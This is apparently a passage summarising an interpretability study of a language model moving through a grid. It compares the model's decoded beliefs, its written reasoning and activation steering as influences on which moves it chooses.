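After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become vaguer. The decoder identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning but only 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that a sharper picture of the grid doesn't explain why reasoning improved the moves.

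The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on the inferred preferences. If those are wrong, a sensible move can look like a failure to act on beliefs. The researchers inferred preferences separately for moves made before and after reasoning. The first set predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new situations, when guessing among four moves would get 25%. The second set predicted 45.2%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the inferred preferences were more accurate.

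Other tests didn't need these preferences. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. They also asked it factual questions about the grid as it reasoned. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of these cases. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

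The model's written reasoning had a much stronger effect on its moves. When Okcu and colleagues showed it the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, it assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that grid. Adding one sentence in favour of its second choice usually made it switch, though less often when it was confident.

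By contrast, shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than shifting it in a random direction. Replacing all the activity at the best layer for the last twelve tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. The reasoning this model has already written is therefore part of its situation, and an observer who changes only the grid leaves out something that often decides the move.
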